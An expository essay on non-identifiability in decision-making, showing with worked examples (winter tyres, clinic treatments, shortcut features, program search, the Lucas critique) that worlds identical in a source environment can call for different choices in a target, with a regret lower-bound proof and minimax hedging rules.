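# Non-identifiability as a barrier to generalisation: when identical behaviour in a source environment hides different optima in a target environment

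## What are the source, the target and the unknown that links them?

In statistics, an unknown quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the available observations fixes its value, and non-identifiable if two different values would produce the same distribution. More observations of the same kind cannot settle a non-identifiable quantity. This is often harmless, but it does harm when someone uses evidence from one setting to make a choice for another, and the right choice depends on the quantity that the evidence leaves open. A team that picks a language model by its score on a public benchmark and then uses it in a hospital may have this problem, and a shop that sets next month's price from last year's sales may have it too.

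### A driver buys winter tyres in August

A driver has to buy winter tyres in August. The dealer stocks a handful of models and owns a test track, where the driver may fit any tyre and brake from 50 km/h as many times as the dealer allows. The driver cares about stopping on an icy road in January. The warm track is the *source environment*, the setting in which a learner can try things and see the results. The icy road is the *target environment*, the setting in which the final choice matters. The tyres are the *candidates*, each written p. In other problems, a candidate might be a medical treatment, a computer program or a trained model.

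The driver does not know and cannot change certain facts that affect how tyres perform in both settings: how well each rubber compound grips at 25 degrees, how much it stiffens below freezing, and how its tread behaves on ice. A *world*, written θ, is one possible account of all such facts, complete enough to determine how every tyre performs in every environment. Exactly one world is true, and it is the same in August and January because the chemistry of the rubber does not change with the weather. This shared world is the only link between source and target, so the driver can learn about ice from a braking run on the warm track only by learning something about θ.

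The same candidate can score differently from one run to the next. Suppose the driver scores each run by the metres of road left before a line 80 metres ahead, so that more is better. The same tyre might leave 67 metres on one run and 66 on the next. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that search for better programs, describes this variation with an *observation model*, P_e(y | p, θ), which gives the probability of each score y when the learner tries candidate p in environment e and θ is the true world. The average of that distribution is the *true performance*, F_e(p; θ). Some evaluators always give the same candidate the same score, in which case P_e puts all its probability on that score.

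The driver follows a *policy*, a rule that uses the results so far to pick the next tyre to try and, after T evaluations, selects the tyre to buy, written p̂. These choices may be random. A *source-confined* policy makes all T evaluations on the warm track and has no other evidence. T can be any positive integer.

January then shows how good the purchase was, and *target regret* measures it:

regret(θ) = max over p of F_target(p; θ) − F_target(p̂; θ)

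If the best tyre in the shop leaves an average of 14 metres to spare on ice and the driver's tyre leaves 5, the regret is 9 metres. Because regret compares averages, one lucky stop does not reduce it. Regret also compares the chosen tyre only with the others in the shop, so if every tyre there grips ice badly, the driver can have zero regret and still fail to stop in time.

### What "identifiable" means, and what it leaves out

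Two worlds θ₀ and θ₁ are *source-equivalent* if P_source(y | p, θ₀) = P_source(y | p, θ₁) for every score y and every candidate p. For example, two worlds might differ only in how much one compound stiffens below freezing, with warm rubber behaving identically in both. Each candidate's August scores would then have the same distribution in both worlds.

The definition requires the whole distribution to match, because enough runs would distinguish worlds with equal averages but unequal scatter. It also requires a match for every candidate, including those nobody has tried. If two worlds disagree about an untried tyre, the driver can fit it and find out, whereas no test in the source can distinguish source-equivalent worlds. Chen and colleagues treat the curable case separately. A search agent that keeps testing close relatives of its favourite program may fail to learn which feature earns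 the score, but it could find out by testing a more varied set of programs.

A feature of the world is *identifiable* from the source if it is the same in all source-equivalent worlds. Average grip at 25 degrees is identifiable from the warm track, but grip on ice is not, unless the driver already knows something that links the two.

The feature may also be a decision. In *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2016) imagine two analysts who advise a campus shop on whether to sell a hoodie at $20 or $28. Each hoodie costs the shop $19. The records show the price and the number sold on each past day, but not the number that would have sold that day at the other price. Each analyst fills that gap differently, and both models reproduce the records exactly. Expected daily profit is $1.11 at $20 and $1.00 at $28 under the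 first model, but $1.07 and $1.36 under the second. So the records do not identify the best price, however many years of them the shop keeps. If expected profit had been higher at $28 under both models, the shop could have chosen the best price without resolving the rest of the uncertainty about demand.

The definition of identifiability does not depend on sample size. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, set sample size aside by supposing that the observer already knows the exact distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite record. Anything the observer still cannot work out is then due to the observation model alone.

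This makes non-identifiability a different problem from the usual ones of noise, small samples and slow training. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the shortfall of a trained neural network into three parts. *Approximation error* is the shortfall of the best network that the chosen design allows. *Statistical error* comes from using a finite sample in place of the whole population, and includes the effect of noise. *Optimisation error* arises because the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to the sample. On average, the total shortfall is at most the approximation error plus twice the statistical error plus the optimisation error. Richer networks reduce the first term, more data reduces the second, and better or longer training reduces the third.

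All three terms refer to the same population. A driver with a rack of superb tyres, a million runs and flawless arithmetic has reduced every term to almost nothing on the warm track, and knows which tyre is best there. The bound has no term for ice because it covers only one environment. This isn't a flaw, but it means that a team can reduce all three terms as far as possible and be no closer to knowing what is best in the target.

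Tests of language models have the same limit. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines seven fixed rules for answering logic questions. One changes its answer only when an edit to the question changes the correct answer. Another keeps its first answer whatever the edit. All seven respond alike to unedited questions in a single answer format, so a benchmark of that kind, however long, cannot separate the one good rule from the six bad ones. Luo and colleagues could separate all seven only by also observing responses to edited questions and in several answer formats.

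An identifiable parameter can still be hard to measure. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of statistical models of choice with an application to language models, includes a parameter that choices between lotteries identify in principle. At the sample sizes in the study, the design with those choices narrowed the interval around the estimate by only about 0.8 per cent. Collecting more data can fix this kind of problem.

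### Two meanings of "parameterisation"

The literature uses the word "parameterisation", and usually the letter θ as well, for two different things. In ExpEvolve, θ stands for the hidden facts about the world that determine how every program scores. In the survey by Jiao and colleagues, θ is the list of weights and biases inside a neural network, which a training algorithm sets. The hidden facts hold whether or not anyone trains a network. An engineer makes the network and its weights, so in the setting above a network is a candidate, like one of the tyres on the rack.

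The meanings overlap when someone uses a fitted model as a theory of the system it was fitted to. *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan, 2026) does this for models of physical systems such as diffusing chemicals, where θ stands for the fitted parameters. In one demonstration, Rowan trained ten small networks, each from a different random start, on noiseless data from the same process. They agreed in the region that the data covered and tended to disagree outside it. We can treat these networks as theories of the process, which makes them ten worlds equally consistent with the data, or as products for sale, which makes them ten candidates that tie in the source. Both descriptions are fair, but an argument that switches from one to the other partway through will go wrong.

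Non-identifiability can also be harmless. If a model computes U = θ₁θ₂F, as in an example of Rowan's, only the product of the two parameters matters, so the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same model in every environment. Neural networks have plenty of this redundancy. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes. It is therefore unremarkable that data do not determine a network's weights, and this matters only if the different weights lead to different behaviour in an environment of interest.

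From here on, θ means a world. Weights go by the name of weights, and they come in where the candidates are trained networks.

### Origins in econometrics

Economists worked out the theory of identification in the 1940s, many of them at the Cowles Commission, an American research group. In Koopmans's simplest example, the price and quantity sold in a market lie where the demand line crosses the supply line, and both lines shift from one period to the next. The observer sees only the crossing points. Any falling demand line and any rising supply line could produce all of these points with suitable shifts, so a longer record would not help the observer determine the slopes.

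Koopmans also asked why a forecaster would need to know the lines behind the distribution of prices and quantities. The distribution is enough as long as nothing changes between the period of observation and the period of the forecast. Once a government alters the tax rate, or consumers change their tastes, the forecaster has to know the structure that produced the old distribution. This is essentially the problem of source and target, with the observation period as the source and the forecast period as the target. The setups differ slightly, because Koopmans lets the structure itself change, while Chen and colleagues hold θ fixed and change the environment.

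A year later, in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave the general definition, for any field in which investigators posit something hidden behind their data. They pointed out that psychologists and biologists had met the same difficulty under other names. They define identifiability relative to a *model*, meaning the set of structures the investigator is willing to consider. A feature is identifiable within that set if all equivalent structures in the set share it.

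An investigator can cheat by excluding inconvenient rivals from the set, which can make almost anything identifiable. The driver, for example, could declare that all rubber stiffens equally in the cold. Koopmans and Reiersol called it a matter of scientific honesty to choose the set from prior knowledge rather than from the wish for an answer. The same test applies to any claim that source results are enough, because that claim rules out the worlds in which they are not.

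Chen and colleagues (October 2026) apply the idea to a newer kind of learner. In ExpEvolve, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the scores guide the next batch, with a limit of 200 programs per mathematical task. The evaluator is the source, and the target is wherever someone intends to use the winning program, such as on a private test. Their theorem about source and target is in an appendix, and they leave a full study of transfer between environments to later work.

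Suppose two source-equivalent worlds have different best candidates in the target, each better than its rivals by some fixed margin. Then no source-confined policy can guarantee the best target choice. For any such policy, expected regret in at least one of the two worlds stays above a fixed amount however large T becomes.

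## How can two worlds look identical in the source and call for different choices in the target?

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example of two worlds that look identical in the source but have different best candidates in the target. The example needs only five kinds of patient and two treatments, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

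### Two treatments and five kinds of patient

A clinic can give each patient one of two treatments, d = 0 or d = 1. It then records the patient's blood pressure Z, where 1 means good, and the outcome Y, where 1 means recovery. A variable U, which the clinic cannot observe, stands for everything else about the patient that matters, such as fitness and attitude to health. U takes the values 1 to 5, each with probability 0.2. Patients with U = 1 or U = 4 have good blood pressure under either treatment, and the rest do not.

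The source is the clinic as it stands, where doctors may try either treatment on as many patients as they like. In the target, every patient also takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure, Z, at 1, and the clinic has to choose a treatment for these patients. Fixing Z this way is an *intervention*, written do(Z = 1), because the drug overrides whatever normally determines Z.

Bellot and colleagues write down two sets of rules for who recovers, here called world A and world B.

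| Rule | Kinds that recover if Z = 1 | Kinds that recover if Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| World A, d = 0 | 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| World A, d = 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4 |
| World B, d = 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| World B, d = 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |

Although the rules look quite different, each kind of patient has only one value of Z in the source, so half of each rule never applies to that kind. For example, patients of kind 3 always have Z = 0 there, and in both worlds they recover under treatment 0 but not under treatment 1. The next table shows the results for all five kinds, and its source columns hold for both worlds.

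| U | Z, source | Y, source, d = 0 | Y, source, d = 1 | Y, target, A, d = 0 | Y, target, A, d = 1 | Y, target, B, d = 0 | Y, target, B, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

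The clinic sees only Z and Y, so what matters is P_d(Z, Y), the probability of each pair of values under treatment d. Adding up the rows gives the same figures in both worlds:

| Treatment | Z = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 0 | Z = 0, Y = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| d = 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Data from a million more patients would only make the estimates of these eight numbers more precise. Once the second drug sets Z to 1, however, world A gives recovery rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, while world B gives 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1. The best choice is therefore treatment 1 in world A and treatment 0 in world B, and the wrong choice lowers the recovery rate by 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

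The clinic can't solve this problem by looking only at the patients who already have good blood pressure. All of them recover under treatment 1 and half recover under treatment 0, which seems to favour treatment 1 overwhelmingly, but these patients are all of kinds 1 and 4. The second drug gives kinds 2, 3 and 5 the same blood pressure without making them the same in other respects, and the target recovery rates are not 1 and 0.5 in either world.

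Once Z is fixed at 1, the worlds differ only in what happens to patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, and the source never contains a patient of those kinds with Z = 1. A test that revealed U would not tell the doctors which world they were in, because the source results are the same in every row. But it would let them notice that they had never seen a patient of kind 2 with good blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues apply the example to an AI system's beliefs. World A is the real environment, and world B is a model of it that the system might have learned instead. Both worlds give the correct effect of each treatment in training, so an observer cannot predict from the system's behaviour there which treatment it will prefer for patients on the second drug. In this report, both worlds are accounts of the patients themselves, but the arithmetic is the same. Bellot and colleagues also derive bounds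 on the gap between treatments, which can rule out some choices in other cases but cannot rule out either treatment in this one.

They chose the rules to produce the switch, so the example proves that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. Knowing what causes these pairs helps in judging that, and at least four overlapping mechanisms can produce them.

### Features that never come apart

If two features always occur together in the source, a world where one of them matters gives the same results there as a world where the other one matters. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built a task like this from images of handwritten digits. Each image has a pointer digit, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large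 pointer selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. The digits vary in colour from green to red, and in the source images the large ones are close to red and the small ones close to green.

In the *shape world*, labels depend on which digits are in the image. The *hue world* uses the same rule, except that a digit counts as large when its ink is nearer to red than to green. An image with a red 7 as the pointer and a red 9 on the right has label 1 in both worlds. If the 9 is recoloured green, the label stays 1 in the shape world but becomes 0 in the hue world. No source image contains a green 9, so every network gets the same source score in both worlds.

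Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 source images, and the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. On images with one digit edited, their answers differed from the shape world's labels 26 per cent of the time, because they had learned to rely on the ink. The task's designers meant the label to depend on shape, but nothing in the images or labels showed this.

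The equivalence is also easy to break. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random hue, the error on edited images fell to 3 per cent as the training set grew. A few mismatched digits are enough to make the source labels differ between the two worlds, so more data then helps.

Features can also occur together just because the learner has never separated them, as when a search agent tests only close variants of its preferred program. In an example from Chen and colleagues, all the agent's circle-packing programs use the same starting arrangement and the same refinement step. The agent can separate the two by writing a program that uses only one of them. This approach doesn't work for the digits, because testing a different network does not change the images.

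### Inputs the source never visits

The green 9 is an input that never occurs in the source. Such gaps cause trouble even when no two features are tied together.

Suppose a hospital never gives drugs A and B together, because a guideline forbids it. Its records show that 40 per cent of patients recover with neither drug, 50 per cent with A alone and 60 per cent with B alone. A doctor in another country has a patient who is already on A and wonders whether to add B. In one world, 80 per cent of patients recover on the combination, so the doctor should add B, but in another only 20 per cent recover, so the doctor should not. Both worlds fit the hospital's records equally well. A pharmacologist may have good reasons to doubt one of them, but those reasons come from outside the records.

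We can think of a world as a table with one cell for each combination of inputs. Khanzadeh and colleagues analyse the noise-free case in which each cell holds a yes or a no. The data fill in the cells for combinations that occur, and every way of filling in the rest fits equally well, so m empty cells leave 2^m possible worlds. A table for ten drugs has 1,024 cells, and a hospital that never gives more than one drug at a time fills only 11 of them, which leaves 2^1,013 possible worlds.

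Some cells are empty only because the combination is rare. More data will fill these, and a large enough held-out test may catch a model that has guessed them wrongly. Other cells are empty because the combination has probability zero in the source. Held-out data from the same source will never contain it, so a model can pass every such test whatever it guesses for that cell. The tyre buyer's problem in August is of the second kind, because no run on the warm track happens below freezing.

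### Hidden common causes

People's decisions often depend on a factor that also affects the outcome. If nobody records that factor, the data can be badly misleading about the decision's effect.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. This happens because some people have a natural resistance to the disease, and only they develop a certain symptom. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. An official who had only a list of who took the drug and who survived could not rule out a world in which the drug accounts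 for the whole difference and everyone should take it.

In a smaller example by Bareinboim and colleagues, two worlds match exactly. Let X = 1 if a patient gets a treatment and Y = 1 if the patient recovers, and let U₁ and U₂ be hidden fair coins that come up 0 or 1.

- In the world where the treatment is useless, X = U₁ and Y = U₂.
- In the world where it works, a patient gets the treatment when the coins match. The patient recovers if U₁ = 1, and also if U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and the patient has had the treatment.

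The treatment makes a difference only to patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, who never get it because their coins do not match. In both worlds, each of the four combinations of X and Y therefore appears in a quarter of the records, so treatment and recovery look independent. If doctors treat everyone, half of the patients recover in the world where the treatment is useless and three quarters in the world where it works. If they treat no one, half recover in either world. If treating a patient costs an eighth of what a recovery is worth, the best policy is to treat no one in the world where the treatment is useless and everyone in the world where it works.

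Bareinboim and colleagues prove a much more general result, the *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*. It concerns *structural causal models*, sets of rules like those above in which each recorded variable is a function of other variables and hidden ones, and the hidden ones have a probability distribution. Such a model determines facts at three layers: what an onlooker would see, what would happen under each intervention, and what would have happened to the same individual if something had been different. The theorem states that facts at a lower layer almost never determine all the facts at a higher layer. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception.

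Every structural causal model, without exception, has a rival that gives the same observations but a different result for at least one intervention. If the recorded variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues construct the rival by letting a single hidden variable drive all of them, with no recorded variable affecting any other. If the variables are independent, their rival instead includes a dependence that does not show up in the observations, as in the coin example. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats the same result as a formal version of the adage that correlation does not imply causation without further assumptions.

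So an onlooker can always explain a pattern by a hidden common cause, however much data there is. This doesn't always put the onlooker at risk of choosing badly. The theorem guarantees a disagreement about some intervention, but it may not be one anyone is considering, and the disagreement may be too small to change which option is best. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, because partial knowledge of what affects what can often make it possible to infer the effects of interventions from observations.

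The theorem compares intervening with only observing, but a learner in the source can usually do some experiments. If doctors assign a treatment at random, no hidden variable can influence who gets it, and the records then show what the treatment does in that setting. Similarly, if a search agent can run any program it likes, no hidden variable determines which programs it runs. Hidden causes can still mislead the learner through variables it does not control. In Bellot and colleagues' example, the clinic can experiment freely with the treatments but not with blood pressure, which is what changes in the target.

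### Scores that are too coarse

Sometimes two worlds do differ in the source, but the score does not record the difference. Suppose a clinic compares two painkillers using a form with one box, for "better". Patients tick it 70 per cent of the time with either drug. In one world, the first drug removes these patients' pain completely and the second only dulls it. In another world, the effects are reversed. Both worlds give the same distribution of ticks, so collecting more forms would not distinguish them. A surgeon whose patients need complete relief would choose the first drug in one world and the second in the other.

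Here the patients know the answer, and the clinic could learn it without leaving the source by asking a better question. This makes a coarse score different from an input that never occurs. It also means that source-equivalence depends on what counts as a source result. The two worlds are equivalent if the learner sees only the ticks, but talking to the patients would distinguish them.

### Do the examples from program search hold up?

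Chen and colleagues give two examples meant to satisfy the conditions of their theorem, which call for source-equivalent worlds whose best programs in the target differ by a fixed margin. One example is fine once its wording is changed, but the other is doubtful.

In one example, the source is a public benchmark and the target is deployment. One program relies on a stable, causal feature, and another relies on a shortcut feature that matches the labels perfectly on the benchmark but not in deployment. The theorem also requires a second world, identical on the benchmark, in which the "shortcut" program is best in deployment. Such a world makes sense only if the feature is a shortcut in one world and not in the other. If it were a shortcut in both, the stable program would be best in both and there would be no dilemma.

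Suppose features G and H both match the labels on the benchmark but differ in deployment. The labels keep following G in one world, making H the shortcut, and keep following H in the other, making G the shortcut. This is the problem of shape and hue again, and it meets the conditions as long as programs that behave identically count as a single candidate. Anyone who already knows which feature is the shortcut has evidence from outside the benchmark and can pick the program that uses the other feature.

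In the doubtful example, programs look for ways to pack circles without overlap. The source environment uses a loose checker, which tolerates overlaps of up to about a millionth to allow for rounding, and the target uses an exact checker, which tolerates none. Chen and colleagues correctly point out that the ranking of programs can differ between the two checkers. They add that one can construct two hypotheses that agree under the loose checker but disagree about which program is best under the exact one.

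A circle packing is a list of positions and radii, so a searcher who has the list can calculate whether any two circles overlap. If two "worlds" assign different exact scores to the same list, at least one of them contains a mathematical mistake. A searcher who hasn't done the calculation yet can still learn the answer. The example satisfies the conditions only if we stipulate that the searcher sees only the loose score, which makes it an artificial case of a coarse score. Chen and colleagues also describe the hypotheses as indistinguishable for all *queried* programs, whereas the theorem requires this for all programs, including untried ones.

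The example works if the competition keeps its final checker secret, so that entrants do not know whether it is loose or exact. Program G finds slightly larger circles with tiny overlaps, and program H finds slightly smaller circles with none. G wins if the final checker is loose, but H wins if it is exact, because an exact checker rejects any overlap. Entrants cannot find out which checker will be used by testing on the public loose one, because the answer depends on the organisers' choice and not on geometry.

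The stakes also depend on how the exact checker treats an overlap. If it rejects the whole packing, the entrant loses everything. If the entrant may repair the packing first, shrinking every radius by a millionth is enough. When the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles, this repair lowers it by 26 millionths, which might change the ranking but would matter to hardly anyone.

### Economic policy and the Lucas critique

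Economists faced a serious case of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. By the 1970s they were using large statistical models of national economies to forecast and to compare policies. The models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that the models could not support this conclusion, however well they forecast. Here the source is the economy under the old policy, and the target is the economy under a new one.

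Lucas's argument starts from the fact that the equations summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect. Households, for example, spend more of a rise in income if they expect it to last. How strongly spending responds to this year's income therefore depends on how much of the past variation in income was lasting. A policy that changes that share will also change the response, and an equation that fitted the old data will then predict spending incorrectly.

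A simple example shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose people have always expected 2 per cent inflation, though actual inflation has varied from year to year. In the *trade-off world*, the unemployment rate is 7 minus half the inflation rate. In the *surprise world*, only unexpected inflation matters, and the unemployment rate is 6 minus half the difference between actual and expected inflation. With expectations fixed at 2 per cent, the two formulas are identical, so even a single year of 6 per cent inflation would lower unemployment to 4 per cent in both worlds.

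Now the government considers holding inflation at 6 per cent permanently, and people come to expect it. Unemployment stays at 4 per cent in the trade-off world but returns to 6 per cent in the surprise world. If inflation stays at 2 per cent instead, unemployment is 6 per cent in both worlds. If the government judges four points of inflation to be as bad as one point of unemployment, the new policy leaves the country better off by the equivalent of one point of unemployment in the trade-off world, and worse off by the same amount in the surprise world.

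Lucas distinguished this problem from ordinary estimation error. Lucas was concerned that a change of policy would change the true equations, so even perfect knowledge of the old ones would not help. Lucas did not criticise the forecasters, who kept their models accurate by regularly adjusting them to recent data. If the equations drift in the way this practice suggests, short-term forecasts can have small errors while the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is infinite.

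Lucas describes a structure that changes with the policy, whereas a world θ stays fixed. The two descriptions are compatible because how people form expectations and respond to them belongs in θ, and the policy belongs in the environment. The equations that economists estimate depend on both.

Economists disputed whether the rival theories fit the same data. Sargent (1975), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, argued that they were equivalent. McCallum (1979), in *On the observational inequivalence of classical and Keynesian models*, made the opposite case, and Sargent published a reply. The numerical example shows why such disputes depend on details of the historical record. Its two worlds are equivalent only because expectations never changed. If people had once expected inflation of 3 per cent and got it, unemployment that year would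 have been 5.5 per cent in the trade-off world and 6 per cent in the surprise world.

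## Why can no policy confined to the source be sure of the target optimum?

Chen and colleagues prove that when two source-equivalent worlds have different best choices in the target, a learner cannot get round the problem with a bigger budget or a cleverer way of searching. Their proof is short, but it depends closely on its premises.

### The three premises

Take two worlds, θ₀ and θ₁, and suppose the following.

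1. *The worlds are source-equivalent.* Each candidate's source scores have the same distribution in both.
2. *Their best target choices differ by a margin.* Candidate p₀ is best in the target if θ₀ is true, and a different candidate p₁ is best if θ₁ is true. In each world the best candidate beats every other by at least Δ, where Δ is greater than zero.
3. *The policy is source-confined.* It has a budget of T evaluations.

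Then for every T, the policy's expected target regret is at least Δ/2 in at least one of the two worlds.

The second premise needs the word "different", because a candidate that is best in both worlds is a safe choice. Chen and colleagues include the word in their main statement but omit it from the conditions of their formal version, even though the proof relies on it. The margin rules out cases in which the wrong choice is nearly as good as the right one.

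Chen and colleagues describe the third premise as a policy that can interact only with the source, but their proof also needs the policy to be the same rule in both worlds. Suppose a language model chooses the tyre, and its training text included reviews of winter tyres. The model has never run a test on ice, but if the rubber had been different, the reviews would have been different too, and so might the model's choice. Its policy therefore depends on the true world through the reviews, and the theorem does not apply to it. A policy is source-confined only if its designers have not built in evidence about the target that other people collected earlier.

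### The proof

A *transcript* is the full record of a run: each candidate the policy tried, each score, and the final choice. The main step is to show that transcripts have the same distribution in both worlds.

The record is empty before the first evaluation, so it is the same in both worlds. Suppose the record after t evaluations has the same distribution in both worlds. The policy picks the next candidate by applying one fixed rule to that record, so the record with this candidate added still has the same distribution in both. Source-equivalence means that the evaluator's score for any given candidate has the same distribution in both worlds, so the record after t + 1 evaluations does too. By induction, the record has the same distribution in both worlds after T evaluations, when the policy applies its rule once more to select p̂.

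The same reasoning fits in one formula. If π stands for the policy's choice probabilities, the probability of a transcript in world θ is

π(p₁) × P_source(y₁ | p₁, θ) × π(p₂ | p₁, y₁) × P_source(y₂ | p₂, θ) × … × π(p̂ | all earlier results)

where, in this formula only, the subscripts number the evaluations. The π factors do not contain θ, and each P_source factor has the same value in both worlds. The products are therefore equal.

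The final choice therefore has the same distribution in both worlds. A policy that selects p₀ with probability 0.7 when p₀ is best also selects it with probability 0.7 when p₁ is best.

Let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that the policy selects p₀ and p₁. It cannot select both, so q₀ + q₁ is at most 1. In θ₀, selecting anything other than p₀ gives regret of at least Δ, so expected regret is at least Δ(1 − q₀). Likewise, expected regret in θ₁ is at least Δ(1 − q₁). These two bounds add up to Δ(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is at least Δ, so expected regret is at least Δ/2 in at least one of the two environments.

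Nothing in this argument requires noise, so it also covers evaluators that always give the same candidate the same score.

### Luck, budget and intelligence

Under the theorem, a driver can still choose correctly by luck. A driver who always buys p₀ has zero regret if θ₀ is true and regret of at least Δ if θ₁ is true. The driver cannot tell from the August results which is true, and so has no guarantee of being right that holds in both cases.

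The bound and its proof don't depend on how many evaluations the policy makes or how it chooses what to try. The bound holds even if the policy's designer knows exactly how every tyre would perform on ice in θ₀ and in θ₁, and has unlimited computing power. The designer still has to write one rule for both worlds, and the rule will receive the same distribution of results in each. With only two candidates, even the most elaborate policy differs from a weighted coin only in its probability of ending with p₀.

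Source evidence can still be useful. If a shop stocks fifty tyres and forty-eight are bad in both worlds, warm runs may well identify the bad ones. A driver who skips testing and buys at random will probably do much worse than Δ/2, which is only a lower limit on what the best policy can guarantee.

Research on *partial monitoring* found the same limit for learners who act repeatedly. In a partial monitoring game, the learner chooses an action in each of n rounds and suffers a loss, but the feedback may not reveal that loss. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) classifies games with finitely many actions by how the best policy's worst-case total regret grows with n. Total regret is zero in trivial games and, ignoring logarithmic factors, grows like n^(1/2) in easy games and n^(2/3) in hard ones, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero in all three.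 In the remaining games, which the paper calls hopeless, no combination of feedback lets the learner tell certain competing good actions apart. Total regret therefore grows in proportion to n, and the average does not shrink towards zero. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits Piccolboni and Schindelhauer with showing in 2001 that inadequate feedback leads to this linear growth.

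### One bad world for each budget

Chen and colleagues state their theorem with the quantifiers in the wrong order. They write that there is a single world i in which the policy's expected regret is at least Δ/2 for every budget T. Their proof shows only that, for each T, the expected regret is at least Δ/2 in at least one of the two worlds, and that world may change with T.

A policy could ignore its results and select p₀ when the number of evaluations, T, is even and p₁ when T is odd. With 100 evaluations, its regret is zero in θ₀ and at least Δ in θ₁. With 101, the reverse is true. Neither world gives this policy high regret at every budget, so the printed statement is false. The correct statement is that for every policy and every budget, there is a world in which expected regret is at least Δ/2.

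A team with a fixed budget faces a bad world with or without the correction. Even with the correction, regret cannot shrink to zero in both worlds as the budget T grows. There are infinitely many budgets and only two worlds, so at least one world must be the bad one for infinitely many budgets. If the policy's choice probabilities do not depend on T, the printed version is also true.

### How much can a careful policy guarantee?

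Δ/2 is a rough figure, because it uses one margin for both worlds. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the wrong choice costs Δ₀ in θ₀ and Δ₁ in θ₁. A policy that selects p₀ with probability q has expected regret Δ₀(1 − q) in θ₀ and Δ₁q in θ₁. Raising q reduces the first and increases the second, so the worse of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at q = Δ₀/(Δ₀ + Δ₁), and expected regret in both worlds is then

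Δ₀Δ₁/(Δ₀ + Δ₁).

The clinic choosing a treatment for patients on a second drug faces margins of 0.6 and 0.4. It should give treatment 1 with probability 0.6, which leaves an expected regret of 0.24 in either world. The general theorem has to use the smaller margin for both worlds, so its lower bound on regret is only 0.2.

Economists know this rule from the work of Charles Manski. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2021) describes his result for a treatment that might help or harm, where even perfect data would not show which. To minimise the worst regret, the planner treats a fraction of the population equal to the greatest possible benefit divided by the sum of the greatest possible benefit and the greatest possible harm. The clinic can follow the rule by giving treatment 1 to a random 60 per cent of its patients and treatment 0 to the rest, instead of tossing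 one coin for everyone. If there are many patients, this loses about 0.24 recoveries per patient in either world.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, work out when this hedge is optimal with noisy data. In their main example, a government is considering a policy that other countries have tried. It assumes a limit on how much the policy's effects in two countries can differ, which depends on how unlike the countries are. Let B be the largest possible difference between the effect at home and the effect in the most similar country, and let σ be the standard error of that country's estimate. If B is less than about 1.25σ, the government minimises its worst-case regret by adopting the policy outright if a weighted sum of the foreign estimates is positive and rejecting it otherwise. If B is greater, no cut-off rule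 of this kind is optimal, and the government should sometimes adopt the policy for only part of the population.

Several ways of hedging may be equally good. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' numerical example, B = 18.75 and σ = 3.9. If the nearest country's estimate is 5, the government adopts the policy for about 63 per cent of people under either of two optimal rules. If the estimate is 20, it adopts the policy for everyone under one rule and for about 92 per cent under the other. The rules have the same worst-case regret, so the government cannot use that criterion to choose between them.

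Admissibility is even less help. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This criterion usually eliminates many rules. For example, when a normally distributed estimate measures the effect itself, statisticians can discard every rule except simple cut-offs. But Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, once the data can leave the sign of the effect open, every rule in their setting is admissible, including one that adopts the policy only when the estimates look terrible. The two-candidate case shows why this is plausible. Any change in q that helps in one world does harm in the other, so every value of q is admissible.

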